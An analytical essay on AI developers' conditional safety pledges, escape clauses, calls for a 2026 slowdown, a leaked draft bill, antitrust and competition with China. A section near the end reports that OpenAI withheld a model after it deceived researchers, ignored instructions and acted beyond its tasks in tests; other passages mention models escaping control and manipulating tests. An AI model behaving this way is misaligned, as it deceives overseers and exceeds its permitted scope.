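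Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the law behind it. Meta thereby gave up an easy way to show compliance, but it still had to obey the law, under which the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. A company therefore escapes much less by staying out of the code than by ignoring a voluntary pledge.

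### What a limit becomes when a rival ignores it

Almost from the start, company safety policies have made allowances for careless rivals. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI in a way that threatened catastrophe. By 2024 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if others did too. Meta's framework focused on dangers that its models would "uniquely" make possible, so a dangerous release by another developer could make Meta's own model count as less of a problem.

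OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, tell the public about the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

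Anthropic (2026) announced a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places much of the old safety standard among its recommendations for the industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

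Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But its firm promises to delay a model now apply only to "highly capable" models, and in only two situations. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI could do much of the research without meeting this standard, if overall progress was no faster than before.

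The two companies' rules differ most when information is poor, as this comparison shows:

| Situation | OpenAI's 2025 rule | Anthropic's 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Keep the limit | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals are demonstrably careful | Keep the limit | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
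| Nobody can tell how careful a close rival is | Keep the limit | No promise to delay |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | May loosen the limit, under four conditions | No promise to delay |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the default matters. Suppose a company has one close rival, which has an 80 percent chance of being careful, and outsiders can find out whether it is careful only half the time. OpenAI could loosen its limit when the rival is known to be careless, which happens 10 percent of the time. Anthropic would have to match its rival when the rival is known to be careful, which happens 40 percent of the time. The other 50 percent of the time, nobody knows, so OpenAI's limit holds and Anthropic has no duty to delay. With six such rivals, each independent of the others, OpenAI would have grounds to loosen its limit 47 percent of the time, while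 Anthropic's duty would apply less than 1 percent of the time. Better information about rivals would help far more under Anthropic's rule, which may be one reason the company now argues for outside evaluators in every laboratory.

The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also added in April 2026 that it might pause in situations its conditional promises didn't cover, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

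### Reciprocity or a ready-made exit

Conditional restraint is the sensible policy in a stag hunt, and a promise to match careful rivals gives those rivals a reason to be careful. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. But Anthropic requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and it will seldom have that evidence in a close race.

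Another difficulty is that the companies themselves decide when an exception applies. The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty required a warning and a three-month wait. OpenAI promises a public announcement but no waiting period, and it judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's procedure includes a stronger internal check. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and an independent trust must both approve, though neither is an outsider as a rival or a regulator would be.

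The argument that a company would add little risk can also mislead when several companies make it. Suppose one careless developer's model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each of five other developers would add 2 percentage points by loosening its safeguards. Each can truthfully say that it adds little, but together they would double the chance of disaster to 20 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if OpenAI considers how other companies will respond to its decision. Under its own requirement, Anthropic would at least have to describe the total risk openly, even when its share is small.

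Anthropic justified its change by arguing that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

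Anthropic gave up a limit because it expected others not to observe one, much as a member leaves an institution it expects others to abandon. But its position differed in important ways from that of the first leaver in Aarne and Petrie's model. The pledge was Anthropic's own, not part of a treaty, and the company announced the change openly, so it gained no secret head start. Its main rivals already had escape clauses, and they could not have been relying heavily on Anthropic's restraint.

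Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy probably weakened expectations that AI companies will keep their commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises by AI companies as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If the race to the top works because companies copy the most careful developer, they may also copy it when it weakens its commitments.

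Admitting that a promise has become unrealistic has some merit, since a company that publicly kept a pledge it planned to ignore would mislead its rivals and regulators. But Anthropic had presented its pause commitment as a model for others, and a policy that the company can drop before anyone has tested it gives them a weak basis for their own.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that slowing down would become an option. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman wanted laboratories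 to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government.

On 12 September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, whatever its rivals did, Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

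He also explains why he wants to slow down now when he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time, he writes, were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The value of waiting then depends on what researchers do with the time. His argument is also in some tension with the main purpose of the 2023 letter, which was to give society time to prepare before such models existed.

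Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. He thinks the companies see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, though in a stag hunt they could be just as afraid to slow down alone. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) calls their agreement a rare moment but points out that other forces were still pushing for speed.

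People also agree more easily to a slowdown when they mean different things by it. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal as a call to slow the rollout of powerful tools, but Amodei wants to slow the rate at which the models improve. A company could delay its public releases, which would slow its sales, and still continue the race by using its best models internally to build the next ones.

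| | Offered to do alone | Wanted only with others |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | Nothing as a group | Tools for pacing, built through an international effort |
| Amodei, September | Let outside evaluators into Anthropic | Limits on the rate of progress |
| Altman, September | Delay OpenAI's public listing | A general slowdown |
| Hassabis and Musk, September | No comparable step | A general slowdown |
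| Amodei, November | Take first steps towards the rules he proposed | Legal limits on speed |

Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it offered to do in September, and notes that the White House accord encourages others to take similar steps. The evaluators make it easier for rivals to trust what Anthropic says, but they don't themselves slow the company down.

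*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

### A bill in private and a plan in public

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing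 an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state laws.

In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates say the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company long known for promoting safety as suddenly on the defensive. The word "imminent" is the main problem for anyone who wants to pace development, since pacing means slowing down before a danger becomes imminent. Amodei was alarmed by what a more capable version of OpenAI's rogue swarm might do later.

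Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company's draft bill turned proposals from June into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked for it, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Amodei had himself complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Cimino and Mowshowitz may both be right. Laws take months to draft, but that autumn Anthropic's private lobbying did not match its public call for a slowdown.

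The company said it would revise the bill. On 30 November Amodei published the outline of a stronger law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and pacing of frontier development. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

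Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and may pass a bill to regulate AI, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

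### Whom the rules would protect

Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The charge has a basis, because large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $10 billion, but 20 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales.

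Anthropic would exempt small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer burdens on companies that aren't working at the frontier, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work. The exemption would protect companies only while they stay small, so a challenger about to reach the frontier would take on the full burden just as it began to threaten the leaders.

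A speed limit has a different effect from an audit. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a rule makes every developer wait three months before using a new class of model to build the next. The leader has to wait first, which cuts its lead to three months. The lead returns to six months once the rival has waited too. The rule therefore makes the leader easier to catch for a while and doesn't permanently widen its lead. A leading company that only wanted protection from rivals would do better to ask for expensive licences.

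In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that it is fair to ask whether companies calling for a slower race are serving their own interests. She found this suspicion harder to sustain after the September warnings, which included Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation over the race to build self-improving AI. Coxon's departure is better evidence of sincerity than any executive's essay, since he gave up his job. But a limit may make everyone safer even if a leading company favours it partly because it is ahead.

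### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society said that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that defendants can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition is itself dangerous.

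Amodei is presumably referring to antitrust law when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asks for government support. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, though it would need to prevent companies from using the exemption to fix prices.

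Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' conduct. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, publishing its safety research or giving evaluators access. Conditional promises like Anthropic's are also easier to defend than a pact, because the company decides for itself how to respond to its rivals. A regulator might still object if it saw such a promise as an invitation to delay together.

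### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in tests. By withholding it, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help.

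The loss was probably modest. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement, so its customers already had new models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a delay of no more than about seven weeks compared with an October launch.

The decision is still decent evidence against the view that competition forces every company to release whatever it has. OpenAI acted without waiting for an agreement and did not use its 2025 clause about careless rivals. But the model's faults also made it a worse product. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts doesn't want one that lies or opens applications without permission, and OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident with its own agents. A stricter test of restraint would be whether OpenAI would cancel a model that worked well for customers and was dangerous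 mainly to other people. Cancelling a release also doesn't show that OpenAI slowed its research, since it might have kept learning from the model internally.

Anthropic probably gave up more in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. Its restraint therefore delayed the public race by a few months at most and helped OpenAI become widely known, though Anthropic later recovered from being second. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or a large part of its lead many times, but outsiders can't easily check each case.

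### Investors and Chinese competitors

Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2024 and tenfold again in 2025. At that rate, revenue grows about 78 percent in three months, so a 90-day wait could look very expensive to shareholders. They would lose less if every developer waited, because most customers who couldn't buy a better model elsewhere would buy the delayed one later. This is another reason a company might sincerely support a joint delay but refuse to wait alone.

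Martin thinks investors are a strong force against any slowdown, even if the executives are sincere. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's September essay, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Anthropic held its offering on 19 November, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever, and Amodei published his plan for speed limits 11 days later. The new shareholders had at least some warning, since he had called for a slowdown two months before they bought. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't require shareholders to accept slower returns.

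Competition from China is the companies' most persuasive reason for refusing to slow down alone. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that when American employees published their July statement, China had spent the year closing the gap and betting on open-source models. Wagman points out that China has the same reason not to slow down alone. Embedded evaluators don't solve this, because Washington learns nothing about Chinese laboratories from evaluators in American ones.

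Wagman, who used to chair a risk group in the international body that fights money laundering, suggests that the two countries should agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden jump in chip use. Specified work would slow when these signs appeared. Her scheme would restrict rivals less in ordinary times than a permanent limit on speed, but they would have to slow down just when a lead looked most valuable. The scheme would therefore still depend on making cheating easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it, as she acknowledges.

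If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Finke estimates, American companies could wait 90 days together without China's agreement and keep more than half of their lead. After a second wait, nearly all of it would be gone, so they couldn't do this with every new generation of models. Amodei was confident at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves, but by December neither they nor the other American developers had agreed on even one such wait.
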